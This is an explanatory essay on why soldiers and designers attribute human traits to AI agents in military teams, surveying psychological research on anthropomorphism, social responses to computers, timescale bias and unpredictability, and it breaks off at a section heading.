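# Why soldiers and designers attribute human traits to AI agents in military teams, and why the habit persists

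## What anthropomorphism is and where soldiers meet AI agents

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, especially mental states such as intentions and feelings, to something that is not human. People do it to pets, storms, gods and cars. Soldiers do it to the machines they work with when they name robots, explain software by what it "wants" and speak of AI agents as teammates. The engineers who build those machines and the officers who write doctrine for them often talk the same way. An AI agent is software, with or without a body, that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal someone has given it. A human-machine team consists of soldiers and partly autonomous machines or software that pursue a shared task and adjust to one another.

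Soldiers may have to guess what a drone or targeting program will do next, and thinking of the machine as a kind of person can shape that guess. Lives may depend on the guess, whereas a driver who calls a car stubborn risks very little. Psychologists have a fairly well-developed account of when people in general think this way, but they know much less about soldiers. Any explanation of why the habit exists and persists in armed forces therefore has to rely partly on research on civilians.

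### The machines

A bomb-disposal robot is a vehicle with cameras and an arm, which an operator steers from a safe distance. Fletcher (2026), in *US Navy, Marines to get L3Harris robots for bomb disposal missions*, reported a deal for 34 large robots of one current model, the T7. The operator makes nearly all the choices, so such a robot hardly counts as an AI agent. Soldiers still name these robots and give them personalities, so the habit of attributing human traits to machines evidently does not require much autonomy.

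Drones that fly with crewed aircraft leave more to the software. The US Air Force calls them Collaborative Combat Aircraft. In the autumn of 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled one of them, Anduril's FQ-44, from the cockpit for the first time, according to Trevithick (2026), in *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*. The pilot gave it "high-level directives" (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*), which means roughly that the pilot set the task and the software handled the flying. Both articles call the pilot a "quarterback", a football term that casts the drone as a teammate who carries out the pilot's call. Many more pilots will soon be in that position if the Air Force keeps to its plan for at least 500 of these aircraft by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

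Targeting and planning software has no body. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir develops. It gathers intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps and analyses them for commanders, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). Defense Department officials say they used it to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The number of users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September. Not all of them pick targets. The Marine Corps, which opened the system to all its commands in October, has also moved its routine situation reports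 into a Maven application, so some Marines use Maven mainly to fill in reports.

Chat assistants reach far more people than any of these. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots for service members, civilian staff and contractors. It offers Google's Gemini and, since August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT. The military version of ChatGPT handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the level of secret, according to Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*. On 22 September a deputy undersecretary of defense said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Two days later Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil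 saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported that higher figure from another briefing by a top official. The two figures conflict if they count users the same way, since one week's users cannot outnumber everyone who has ever logged in. Even by the lower figure, about seventeen people have tried GenAI.mil for every user of Maven, so most American military personnel who deal with AI at all do so through a text box that replies in fluent English.

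The distinction between chat assistants and agents is also fading. Staff had used GenAI.mil to build 100,000 agents by the spring of 2026, and at least one enthusiast talks about such agents in the language of military command. In the opinion essay *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026) describes running dozens of agents in a basement, as a hobby, to hunt for underpriced computer hardware. Nichols calls them subordinates and "agentic warfighters", and writes, "I do not use agents. I command them." Nichols uses this personal language while also understanding how agents work. The essay defines an agent as a model plus "scaffolding", the surrounding software that supplies tools, memory and planning loops. Nichols also concedes that an agent under orders is not answerable as a person is, so the human commander must own every risk.

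### Why learned systems are opaque

A programmer who builds a vehicle-recognition system by hand writes rules, such as one that reports a tank if the object is longer than six metres, has tracks and carries a turret. If the system mistakes a digger for a tank, somebody can read the rules and find the one responsible. In machine learning, nobody writes those rules. Engineers collect many thousands of correctly labelled images, and a training procedure gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system's outputs mostly match the labels. Even if an engineer can inspect every number and trace every calculation, usually no single number stands for a turret, and the trace doesn't give a reason that a person could check. Specialists can recover parts of the structure with effort, but a soldier in the field has neither the numbers nor the training images, only a label on a screen and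 perhaps a confidence score. Such a system is opaque, meaning that its users cannot tell why it produced a given output.

Opacity is a matter of degree and depends on the observer. A hand-written program of a million lines is also opaque to most of its users, but its programmers can, in principle, explain it from the rules they wrote. The builders of a learned system didn't write its rules, so they have to investigate the system to explain what it does.

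The problem applies to future outputs as well as past ones. Nichols cites an example from the published task results of METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success at the long task would be excellent evidence that a human recruit could do the short one, but the same inference can fail for a learned system without any visible warning to the user. A soldier who cannot understand the mechanism still has to predict what the system will do, and talking about what it wants or believes is a ready way to do that.

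### The definition and its neighbours

Psychologists most often cite the definition of anthropomorphism in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007): the tendency to "imbue the real or imagined behavior of nonhuman agents with humanlike ...", such as motivations, intentions and emotions. On this account, the thing observed need not resemble a person. The paper's examples include animals, natural forces, deities and machines, all of which seem to act independently.

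The definition also deliberately leaves open whether the attribution is false, which researchers dispute. *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?* (Bhatti and Robert, 2023) describes several camps. Most researchers on human-robot interaction favour human traits in robots because they expect people to use such robots more readily. Others regard anthropomorphism as a category mistake that distorts people's understanding of machines, and still others think people are born with the tendency and cannot avoid it. Because the definition is neutral, researchers in all these camps can count the same events. They can record that a pilot attributed an intention to a drone without first settling whether drones can have intentions.

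In practice, researchers have not all been measuring the same thing. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) summarises a scoping review by Damholdt and colleagues, which found seven different definitions of anthropomorphism across 57 studies from 2000 to 2020. The most common practice was to give no definition, followed by using the 2007 definition, and then by using "anthropomorphism" to mean the robot's physical shape, which is a different subject. If two experimenters report that anthropomorphism raised cooperation, but one means that participants saw a mind in the robot and the other means that the robot had a head, their results do not support each other.

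Axelsson and Shevlin propose a second word to fix this. They keep "anthropomorphism" for what the user perceives and use "anthropomimesis", or human-like design, for what the developer builds in. Such design may imitate human appearance (a face), behaviour (conversation, gestures) or, more rarely, inner construction, as when engineers copy human joints and muscles. They also adopt Shevlin's earlier distinction between weak and robust imitation. ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that picked out keywords and returned a therapist's stock phrases, is a weak case because it resembled a person only on the surface. Shevlin's examples of robust imitation are ChatGPT and Gemini, both now on GenAI.mil.

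Human-like design and the perception of human likeness usually rise together, but Axelsson and Shevlin argue that the distinction matters for responsibility. When a human-like machine does harm, who is responsible depends on whether the impression came from an aggressive design or from an unusual user. Military robots also show that controlling the design is not enough to prevent the perception. Operators name a tracked robot with a gripper even though it has almost no human-like design, so faces and voices cannot be the whole explanation. The distinction is harder to apply to "kinetic anthropomorphism", a term that, according to Bhatti and Robert, researchers use both for movement that a designer puts into a robot and for the human likeness that an onlooker sees in it.

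Anthropomorphism is related to other attitudes to machines, such as attachment and trust, but differs from them. Attachment is an emotional bond, and an infantryman can be fond of a rifle or a lucky coin without supposing that it thinks. Trust is a willingness to rely on something, as parachutists rely on parachutes. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a survey with co-authors from the US Army's research laboratory, treat trust in automation as a matter of an agent's reliability in uncertain conditions. They distinguish it from mutual trust, which they connect with communication and shared knowledge. Unlike reliance on a reliable device, mutual trust sounds like a relation between people.

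Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, whether or not the machine seems human. An analyst who approves a target because the software has usually been right shows this bias even if the analyst sees the software as only a tool. Removing the name and voice from an interface might therefore reduce anthropomorphism without changing the rate of unchecked approvals.

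Animacy is mere life or liveliness. A robot that twitches and scuttles can seem alive, as a crab does, without seeming to think. Animism, which Bhatti and Robert also separate from anthropomorphism, goes further and attributes a soul. Many words for a machine's behaviour aren't specific to humans. A "sluggish" robot is slow to respond, as an engine or a river can be. But calling the robot "lazy" attributes a human trait to it, because laziness implies that it could have tried harder.

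Researchers also disagree about how this attribution happens. Bhatti and Robert distinguish a mindless form, in which familiar human cues trigger a quick reflex, from a mindful one, in which a person who lacks a better explanation reasons from what they know about people. They struggled to find robot studies that showed when each form occurs. The difference could matter a lot for soldiers, because training may not affect a reflex and a considered inference in the same way.

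### How researchers measure it

Researchers usually measure anthropomorphism by having people rate a machine. The best-known instrument is the Godspeed questionnaire, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Participants watch or meet a robot, then rate it on five-point scales between opposed words, such as "machinelike" and "humanlike" or "unconscious" and "conscious". The average of these ratings is the robot's anthropomorphism score. Separate scales cover animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety, so in principle a researcher can find that a robot seemed lively and pleasant without seeming human. However, the pair "artificial" and "lifelike" appears on both the anthropomorphism and animacy scales, so the two are not fully separate.

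A larger problem for military use is that Godspeed was designed for robots. One of its five anthropomorphism items has respondents rate how rigidly or elegantly the robot moves, and nobody can rate Maven on that. Only the item on consciousness plainly concerns a mental state, so a high score may reflect smooth movement and a natural look more than any belief about intentions.

The ABOT database, a catalogue of robots, starts instead from a robot's physical features. Its compilers record whether each robot has features from a set list, such as eyelashes and a nose, and use them to predict how human-like people will find it. Axelsson and Shevlin object that neither instrument clearly separates design from perception, and that ABOT in particular uses a count of design features to predict perception. A bomb-disposal robot with no nose or eyelashes would get a low prediction regardless of how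 its crew spoke about it.

In other questionnaires, respondents directly rate how far a machine has mental states, such as intentions or emotions. As a control, they also rate it on traits that have nothing human about them, such as durability. Someone who rates every machine highly on everything will score high on both sets of items, while someone who sees a mind in the machine will score high only on the mental ones. This design suits software as well as robots, and it comes closest to the 2007 definition. But the answers people give on a form in a quiet room may not match what they think when a drone turns away from its route.

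### Three remarks put to the test

An operator who says a bomb-disposal robot called Doris "hates gravel" is anthropomorphizing under this definition, because the operator is using a mental state to explain how the robot behaves on loose ground. Naming the robot Doris is not anthropomorphism by itself. A name distinguishes one robot from several, which is also why people name ships and hurricanes, and it may express attachment.

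When a pilot reports that a drone "decided to break off", the word "decided" implies a choice, which ordinarily involves an intention. But the drone's software did select one manoeuvre out of several, and "decided" is a short way to say so. The remark is a brief technical report if the pilot means only that the selection happened on board and not in the cockpit, but it is anthropomorphism in the full sense if the pilot means that the drone weighed the danger and thought better of it. Asking whether the pilot expects the drone to be more cautious next time, as a shaken wingman might be, would help to tell the two apart.

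An engineer who says that a model "knows" a certain target also seems to be anthropomorphising, since knowledge is a mental state. But engineers commonly use the word for something narrower, for instance that the training data included images of this vehicle and that the model labels new ones correctly. A person who knows a tank can usually recognise it under a net, in snow or half behind a wall, and can say when the view is too poor to tell. A colleague who hears "knows" may assume the model can do all of that because it did well on clear images.

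The definition therefore classifies remarks by the trait they attribute, whether or not the speaker means them literally. Real remarks are harder to classify than invented ones. Nichols calls agents "subordinates", which gives them a human role in a hierarchy but doesn't attribute a state of mind. Nichols also says in the same essay that agents can receive a commander's intent. That comes much closer to attributing understanding, so the definition applies more clearly.

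### When people do it more, and who the evidence is about

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed a three-factor theory to explain why a person anthropomorphises some things but not others, and why people differ in this. The first factor, elicited agent knowledge, is the knowledge that comes to mind, usually about people, when someone meets an unfamiliar agent. The more readily it comes to mind and the better it seems to fit, the more human the agent appears. The second, effectance motivation, is the drive to understand, predict and control one's surroundings, which pushes people towards human explanations when they have to make sense of what an agent does. The third, sociality motivation, is the drive for contact and belonging. People who lack human connection are more likely to find something like it in a machine.

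Each factor has an obvious military counterpart: a recruit who has never worked with a drone, a pilot who must anticipate one, and a small unit a long way from home. The match is suggestive, but most of the experiments in this field used civilians. Research on teams of people and machines is similarly limited. Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous agents, most of which took place in laboratories and had limited application to the real world. For example, a volunteer in a simulated rescue loses nothing when the robot fails.

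It is unclear whether the civilian results would overstate or understate how much soldiers anthropomorphise. Danger and isolation should strengthen the two motives, leading soldiers to anthropomorphise more than students do. But soldiers are also trained on their equipment. When a robot stalls, a technician who has replaced its motor controller can draw on technical knowledge as well as knowledge of people, and by the same theory should be less inclined to attribute the stall to a mood. The user counts for Maven and GenAI.mil don't resolve this, since they measure how many people use the systems, not what those people take them to be.

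## Knowledge of people as the first model of an unfamiliar agent

People know far more about people than about any other agent, so they explain a new agent in human terms "until they create an adequate mental model" of it, as Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015) put it in *Anthropomorphism*. This is the idea behind elicited agent knowledge, the first factor in the theory of Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. A technician has to learn how a motor controller works but already knows what it is like to be tired, reluctant or unsure of the ground, and almost any machine that stalls can bring that knowledge to mind. The evidence here again comes from civilians, many of them students.

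### From self-knowledge to a model of the machine

People know their own wishes and hesitations directly, and they learn about other people's by watching and talking to them. When an unfamiliar thing moves by itself or answers a question, this knowledge comes to mind easily because people use it all day. *On seeing human* calls this accessibility. The knowledge must also seem to fit the case, which the paper calls applicability. For example, "it hesitated" suits a vehicle that slows down before a ditch but not a parked lorry. People can correct the human model if they have a better one and enough attention to spare for it.

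Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, tested whether people start from their own knowledge when they judge what a chatbot understands. They showed 327 students recorded exchanges with ChatGPT's voice function. In one exchange, a student called Hannah asks how long the cafeteria will be open, is told she has another half an hour, and goes there. She finds people getting food in one version and locked doors in the other. In both, she then tells the chatbot in the same neutral voice, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot has no information about what Hannah found, so it cannot tell sincere thanks from sarcasm. Yet across six such stories, participants said the chatbot took the remark as sarcastic in 35.8% of cases when events implied sarcasm, and in 1.42% when they did not. Participants' experience with chatbots made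 no detectable difference.

The same data suggest that people also correct themselves, often by not attributing their own reading to the chatbot. Participants recognized sarcasm in 82% of the stories that implied it, but when they had to pick the chatbot's next reply, they chose one that fitted the sarcasm, such as an apology, only 17.7% of the time. The experiment had no human listener for comparison, so it cannot show whether people project more onto a chatbot or onto a person.

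An invented example shows how these steps might occur during a soldier's first week with an autonomous ground vehicle that carries supplies behind a squad. On Monday the vehicle stops at the edge of a field of tall grass. The soldier knows nothing about its sensors but knows why a person would stop there, and concludes that the vehicle doesn't like what it can't see. On Tuesday the soldier predicts that it will stop at a flooded track, because anyone wary of tall grass would be even warier of water, but the vehicle drives straight in.

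On Wednesday a mechanic explains to the soldier that the vehicle measures distance with a laser. Tall grass reflects the beam much as a wall would, while still water reflects so little that the software registers no obstacle. By Thursday the soldier correctly predicts that the vehicle will stop at a camouflage net and knows to keep it away from a pond. On Friday it stops on bare gravel, which the explanation doesn't cover, and the soldier says it is sulking.

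The human model seemed to work on Monday because a cautious person and a machine with a laser scanner both stop at tall grass. The soldier discovered the error only in a case where the two behave differently. The soldier then corrected the model only for obstacles and still had only knowledge of people to go on for everything else.

### The price of missing an agent

Morewedge, Preston and Wegner (2007) report in *Timescale Bias in the Attribution of Mind* that the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie traced this tendency to strong evolutionary pressure to detect other agents, any of which might be an enemy, a predator or an ally. On this argument, people often see agents where there are none because that mistake is less dangerous than missing a real one.

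Suppose a sentry hears 100 rustles in the bushes, 98 caused by the wind and two by an intruder. A false alarm does one unit of harm, say a minute of lost rest, and a missed intruder does 200. A sentry who treats every rustle as an intruder suffers 98 units of harm from false alarms, while one who ignores them all suffers 400. The first sentry is wrong 98 times out of 100 but suffers about a quarter of the harm.

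More generally, if *p* is the probability that an agent is there, raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever *p* × (loss from a miss) is greater than (1 − *p*) × (loss from a false alarm). In this example a miss does 200 times as much damage as a false alarm, so raising the alarm is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1 in 201, or about half a per cent. Natural selection would favour the policy with the smaller expected loss, even if another policy were more accurate. Some theorists go further and propose a special mental mechanism, the "hypersensitive agency detection device". Zlotowski and colleagues describe the evolutionary story as speculation, and nobody can measure how much an early human lost by raising a false alarm.

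Even if people inherited a low threshold for detecting agents, that explains only part of what soldiers do. The threshold affects whether someone senses that an agent is present, and the soldier with the supply vehicle already knows the vehicle is there. It also doesn't explain why the soldier thinks of sulking in particular, since animals such as wolves are agents too. Knowledge of people could explain that, so the two accounts are compatible on this point, but they make different predictions about learning. A mechanic's explanation of the vehicle should weaken the soldier's human model of it, while the inherited threshold need not change.

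Guthrie's argument also depends on false alarms doing little harm. A soldier who assumes the vehicle is cautious may follow it onto a weak bridge, and that mistake could do as much harm as missing an intruder. The argument might explain why the soldier inherited the tendency to attribute human traits, but it doesn't justify relying on that tendency.

### Social rules without beliefs

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people learn social rules so thoroughly that they apply them to anything that gives the right cues, including a computer. Their explanation, called "Computers Are Social Actors" (CASA), does not require people to believe that the machine has a mind.

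In the best-known experiment, from 1994, a computer taught students facts about American culture, tested them and then praised its own teaching. The computer had no face or voice and never called itself "I". Some students then rated the session on the same computer and others on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same computer gave higher ratings, 5.6 against 4.5, just as people are kinder about someone's work when that person asks them. Each group had only ten students.

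In other experiments, people thought that a television set labelled as a specialist showed better content than one labelled as a generalist, according to Nass and Moon. The review *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* reports that people also preferred computers that praised other computers to those that praised themselves. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026), users responded this way even when they denied that computers deserved social treatment. Nass and Moon therefore rejected anthropomorphism as the explanation.

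The most relevant experiment for military teams is *Can computers be teammates?* (Nass, Fogg and Moon, 1996). Fifty-six students ranked 12 items, such as a flashlight and a pistol, by their value for survival in a desert. They then exchanged views with a computer and ranked the items again. The experimenters told some students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and others that they were working as individuals. Separately, they told half the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half that only their own work would count.

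Students who were evaluated together with the computer felt more like its teammates. They thought its information was better and friendlier, although the computer gave everyone the same information, and they moved their rankings closer to its suggestions. In this experiment the shared outcome produced these effects, and the blue label had no detectable effect, although *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions* credits the team colour with such effects. A pilot and a drone on the same mission share an outcome whatever anyone calls the drone, so the pilot might come to treat it as a teammate even if doctrine doesn't encourage it.

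Reeves and Nass argued in *The Media Equation* that the human brain has not evolved fast enough to adapt to modern media, and that "*All* people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media". If CASA is right about this, thirty years of familiarity with computers should not have changed how people respond to them. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment with 132 participants, following the original scripts. The two groups gave the same average rating, 5.7. Participants may have been polite to both computers because they assumed the two shared data over a network. But the original result came from two groups of ten, and the simplest reading is that the effect has faded or was never as large as it looked.

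Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them, which would still include today's AI agents. More recent research gives this mixed support. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) notes that gender stereotypes carry over to computers with gendered voices. But people's politeness declines faster during interactions with AI than during interactions with other people, according to research summarised in *Talking Past the Machine* (2026).

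The broadest comparison is *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026), which covers 162 studies in which people dealt with either an agent or an equally capable human. Trust and task performance were generally similar with both partners, but people were less helpful and less morally engaged with agents, and attributed less agency and responsibility to them. These differences count against the idea that people treat machines just as they treat each other. Zhou and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024, so their results provide little evidence about the newest systems.

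Beliefs about the agent also seem to matter. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert et al. (2026) found that AI outperformed humans only when participants thought they were dealing with a human. If people responded to social cues without thinking, that belief should have made no difference. Unthinking politeness may still explain why a soldier thanks a chatbot, but it doesn't explain why the soldier expects a vehicle to avoid water, since that prediction needs some model of how the vehicle works.

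### Shape, motion and voice

Whichever account is right, some feature of a machine has to make users think of people. A human shape is the most obvious cue, and the size and features of a robot's head strongly affect how human the head looks. Shape can also call up knowledge about particular kinds of people. Zlotowski and colleagues report that people with racial prejudices see a robot as less human-like if it looks like a member of another race. They also cite evidence that how a robot interacts matters more than its body, which would help explain why soldiers see personalities in machines that look like small tanks.

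Motion alone can lead people to attribute human traits to an object with no human shape. In a 1944 study, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometrical figures. Viewers attributed desires and emotions to the figures, which moved at a human pace and performed recognisable actions. Simpler motion is enough to make an object seem alive. According to Morewedge and colleagues, adults and even infants see an object as animate if it changes direction without a physical cause. A supply vehicle that swerves around an obstacle too small for a soldier to see would give this impression.

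Even with other humans, people take speech as a sign of a mind. Chicago Booth describes a study in which recruiters found job candidates more thoughtful and intelligent when they heard a pitch than when they read it. Text can also suggest a person if its style is conversational. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* repeated an earlier experiment and found that a human conversational style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, though the effects were generally smaller than before. Designers can add such cues on purpose, but software that has to take orders in ordinary language will give some of them anyway.

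### Machines that outrun people

Speed is a less obvious cue, and it complicates any account of military AI. Morewedge and colleagues found that people see more mind in things that move at about human speed than in things that move much faster or slower. They call this timescale bias.

In the first study, 240 people rated how fast animals, plants and a rock moved and how much of a mind each seemed to have. The further a target's speed was from human speed, the less mind people saw in it, with average correlations between −0.44 and −0.63 in three samples. An animal's brain weight did not predict how much mind people saw in it. Because these ratings could have reflected existing beliefs about animals such as sloths and houseflies, the second study used unfamiliar targets. Sixty-three students watched films of robots, action figures and an animation, each at one of three speeds. They attributed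 the most mind to targets moving at roughly human speed and were especially reluctant to attribute any to the fastest ones, perhaps because high speed made those targets look automatic.

A third study found the same pattern for pedestrians. In the fourth, a purple blob oozed down a street, always at the same speed, while people in the background moved faster, slower or at the blob's pace. Viewers attributed the most mind to the blob when the people moved at its pace, which suggests that people judge speed relative to the humans around. This effect was small, explaining about 4% of the variation in ratings, and only just reached statistical significance.

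Hernandez, Preston and Hepler (2014), in *Timescale Halo*, also dispute the interpretation, arguing that people may simply think better of someone who moves at an average speed. Preston also co-wrote the original paper. The objection is strongest against the pedestrian study, where participants judged whether the pedestrians looked competent and smart, and weaker against the robot films, where viewers also rated consciousness and intention.

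Morewedge and colleagues explain the bias by its usefulness. Working out what something wants is a waste of time if it moves too fast to catch or avoid, and a fixed rule such as "run away" works better. A ship's automatic gun can track and fire on a missile within seconds, too fast for its crew to respond to each decision, so they need a rule about where to stand and when to switch it off. If the finding carries over, the crew should see less mind in the gun than a bomb-disposal team sees in a robot that moves at walking pace or slower.

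Other fast systems fit this pattern less well. A drone that flies beside a fighter is far faster than a running man, but it keeps pace with the pilot, and the blob study suggests that this may be the comparison that matters. Chatbots write much faster than any person, and people still talk to them as if to someone. But the experiments dealt with visible movement, and chatbot users see hardly any, only sentences they can read at their own speed. An analyst who receives a finished list of targets from Maven never sees the software working either. Great speed may therefore discourage the attribution only when people can see it. This is a guess, because Morewedge and colleagues tested neither weapons nor targeting software.

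### How universal the tendency is

The philosopher David Hume wrote of a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". According to Chicago Booth, however, Epley holds that the tendency varies with age, culture and situation, and that the same driver may treat a car as a machine one day and plead with it the next.

People also differ in how readily they anthropomorphise, and Waytz, Cacioppo and Epley (2010) argue in *Who sees human?* that these differences last. When Epley's team asked whether it would ever be acceptable to destroy Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, people who anthropomorphised more were more likely to object. Zlotowski and colleagues report that women anthropomorphise animals more than men do, but that both sexes are equally likely to anthropomorphise machines.

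The evidence on culture is more limited. Zlotowski and colleagues cite research in which people from some cultures preferred human-like robots to mechanical-looking ones. That preference doesn't show that these people are more likely than others to attribute minds to robots, since someone can like a robot's face without attributing intentions to it.

The habit may still be partly innate. Infants' sensitivity to self-propelled motion suggests that people are born ready to notice agents, or learn to do so very early. But attributing reluctance or loyalty to an agent involves much more than noticing it, and stable differences between adults could come from upbringing as easily as from genes. The evidence does count against the claim that everyone responds to machines in the same automatic way.

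Age provides the clearest example. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, compared 1,530 American adults from four generations and found that the youngest, aged 18 to 26, anthropomorphised a simulated language model least. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, reports that adults under 30 no longer respond to computers socially, while those aged 43 to 51 still do. The preprint attributes this to familiarity, as elicited agent knowledge would predict if young people have learned a better model of computers. However, comparing age groups at one point in time cannot separate the effect of being young from that of growing up with talking devices.

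Familiarity with chatbots also doesn't always stop people from using their own knowledge to guess what a chatbot has understood. The students who expected a chatbot to notice Hannah's sarcasm were 25 on average, and about two-thirds of them had extensive experience with chatbots. Young people may still guess this way even if they are less inclined to rate a machine as human-like.

Armies recruit mostly from the youngest of these groups, while many of their colonels are in their forties. If the preprint's result holds for soldiers, the officers who decide how to use AI agents will respond to them more socially than the privates who work with them do.

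## Opaque machine learning and the need to predict it

Soldiers can always draw on their knowledge of people, but they don't apply it to every machine. Few of them wonder what a generator wants while it is running smoothly. The second factor in the three-factor theory, effectance motivation (the need to predict), could explain why, because soldiers can already mostly predict what a smoothly running machine will do.

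Hume similarly argued that people came to believe in gods because they did not know the causes of events and were "so anxious concerning their future fortune". *Making meaning by seeing human*, a chapter on the psychology of anthropomorphism, treats this mix of ignorance and anxiety as a common reason for wanting to predict and understand. A soldier who works beside an armed drone that runs on machine learning seems likely to know little about the causes of its behavior and to be anxious about what it will do.

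### Johnson's argument about soldiers

James Johnson (2023), in *Finding AI Faces in the Moon and Armies in the Clouds*, applied the theory to armed forces. Johnson, who works on international relations at the University of Aberdeen, puts the central argument in a single sentence. The logic of machine learning is "fuzzy", soldiers have strong incentives to understand AI agents and work well with them, and so the tendency to anthropomorphise these agents "will likely be especially acute". With the theory behind it written out, the argument has five premises and a conclusion:

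1. Soldiers cannot readily explain why a learned system behaves as it does.
2. When people cannot explain an agent's behaviour, they feel a stronger need to predict it.
3. High stakes strengthen that need further, because a wrong guess can cost lives.
4. The more strongly people need to predict an agent, the more they attribute human traits to it.
5. Soldiers have no better model of the system at hand than their knowledge of people.
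6. Soldiers who work with AI agents will therefore be especially inclined to attribute human traits to them.

Johnson presents this as a forecast. Few unclassified studies cover soldiers working with AI, so the article relies mainly on civilian research, and Johnson calls much of its discussion "necessarily conceptual and speculative". The first premise is fairly safe, given how engineers build learned systems. The fourth has the most experimental support, most of it from a single paper. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reported six studies in which students, museum visitors and other civilians judged ordinary computers, household gadgets and robots.

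### Machines that misbehave

Waytz and colleagues first asked 49 students how often they had trouble with the computer they used most, and how far it seemed to "have a mind of its own". Students who reported more trouble also tended to see more of a mind in the computer, with a correlation of .52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Another 63 students rated whether their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, and these ratings had a correlation of .34 with trouble.

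The wording may explain part of the gap between those two figures. English speakers say that a shopping trolley has a mind of its own when it won't go straight, so some of the 49 students may have reported the same trouble twice. "Beliefs and desires" is harder to read as an idiom for bad behaviour. Either way, a survey like this cannot show that the trouble caused the attribution because, as Waytz and colleagues point out, students whose computers often failed might also have owned them for longer or known less about them.

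They therefore ran an experiment in which 32 people read descriptions of 30 robotic gadgets. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner could program Clocky to either run away or jump on them when they pressed snooze. In the unpredictable version, Clocky did one or the other. Each participant read half the descriptions in each version, and the experimenters swapped the versions for the other participants so that the result could not depend on which gadgets were charming.

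Participants then rated each gadget from 1 to 7 on whether it had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The instructions were to take the questions literally. The unpredictable versions averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. Participants also rated the unpredictable versions as less attractive and less efficient, which is the best evidence in the paper that unpredictability raises ratings of mind in particular, not ratings in general.

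The word "unpredictable" might also have made participants think of people, who can be unpredictable. To check, the experimenters asked 39 others whether predictable or unpredictable movement was more typical of a human, and 62% chose predictable. They were also asked which behaviour in a device would remind them more of a human, and 17 chose unpredictable, 15 predictable and seven neither. These answers give little reason to think that the word alone explains the result.

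The next experiment repeated the comparison inside a brain scanner. Twenty-three volunteers memorised which of 32 gadgets were unpredictable, passed a quiz on them and then had six seconds per gadget to rate how far it had a mind of its own. On a scale from 1 to 5, they gave the unpredictable gadgets 2.73 and the predictable ones 1.58. The scan tested whether participants used "mind" only as a manner of speaking. Thinking only about unpredictability should have activated regions that process it, such as the amygdala. Seeing the gadgets merely as alive should have activated the superior temporal sulcus, which responds to the way living things move.

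Neither region was more active for the unpredictable gadgets. The only increase was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, which earlier research had linked to thinking about other people's minds. Activity there also rose and fell with that of other regions involved in such thinking. Waytz and colleagues concluded that seeing a mind in a gadget "may not be mere metaphor".

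The inference is weaker than it looks, because the same part of the brain has other functions. The paper mentions reward and prediction error, which is the difference between what a person expected and what happened, and a study of unpredictable gadgets could easily involve prediction error. The wider pattern of activity supports the inference, but it also resembles the brain's default network, which is active when people are at rest. The volunteers' responses also varied, and four of the 23 gave every gadget the lowest possible rating, whether or not they had learned that it was unpredictable.

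In the fourth study, 55 visitors to a Chicago science museum dealt with a machine directly, typing ten yes-or-no questions to what they thought was the operating system of Asimo, a humanoid robot. The program ignored the questions and answered at random in fixed proportions. One group got five yeses and five noes, a second got eight yeses, and a third got eight noes.

The visitors who got an even mixture of yeses and noes rated Asimo the least predictable, at 2.42 out of 5, and saw the most mind in it, at 1.87. Those who got mostly yeses rated it 2.88 for predictability and 1.57 for mind, and those who got mostly noes rated it 3.79 and 1.26. (One sentence in the paper reverses the predictability result, but the table of averages is clear.) The theory predicts this order. However, the difference in mind ratings between the even-mixture and mostly-yes groups could easily be chance, so the result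 depends heavily on the group that heard "no" eight times.

That group suggests a different explanation. A person who answers ten assorted questions normally says yes to some and no to others, so a machine that keeps saying no looks stuck. When Asimo gave an even mix of yes and no answers, visitors may have seen more of a mind in it because it seemed to consider each question, not because they struggled to predict it.

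### Paying people to predict a robot

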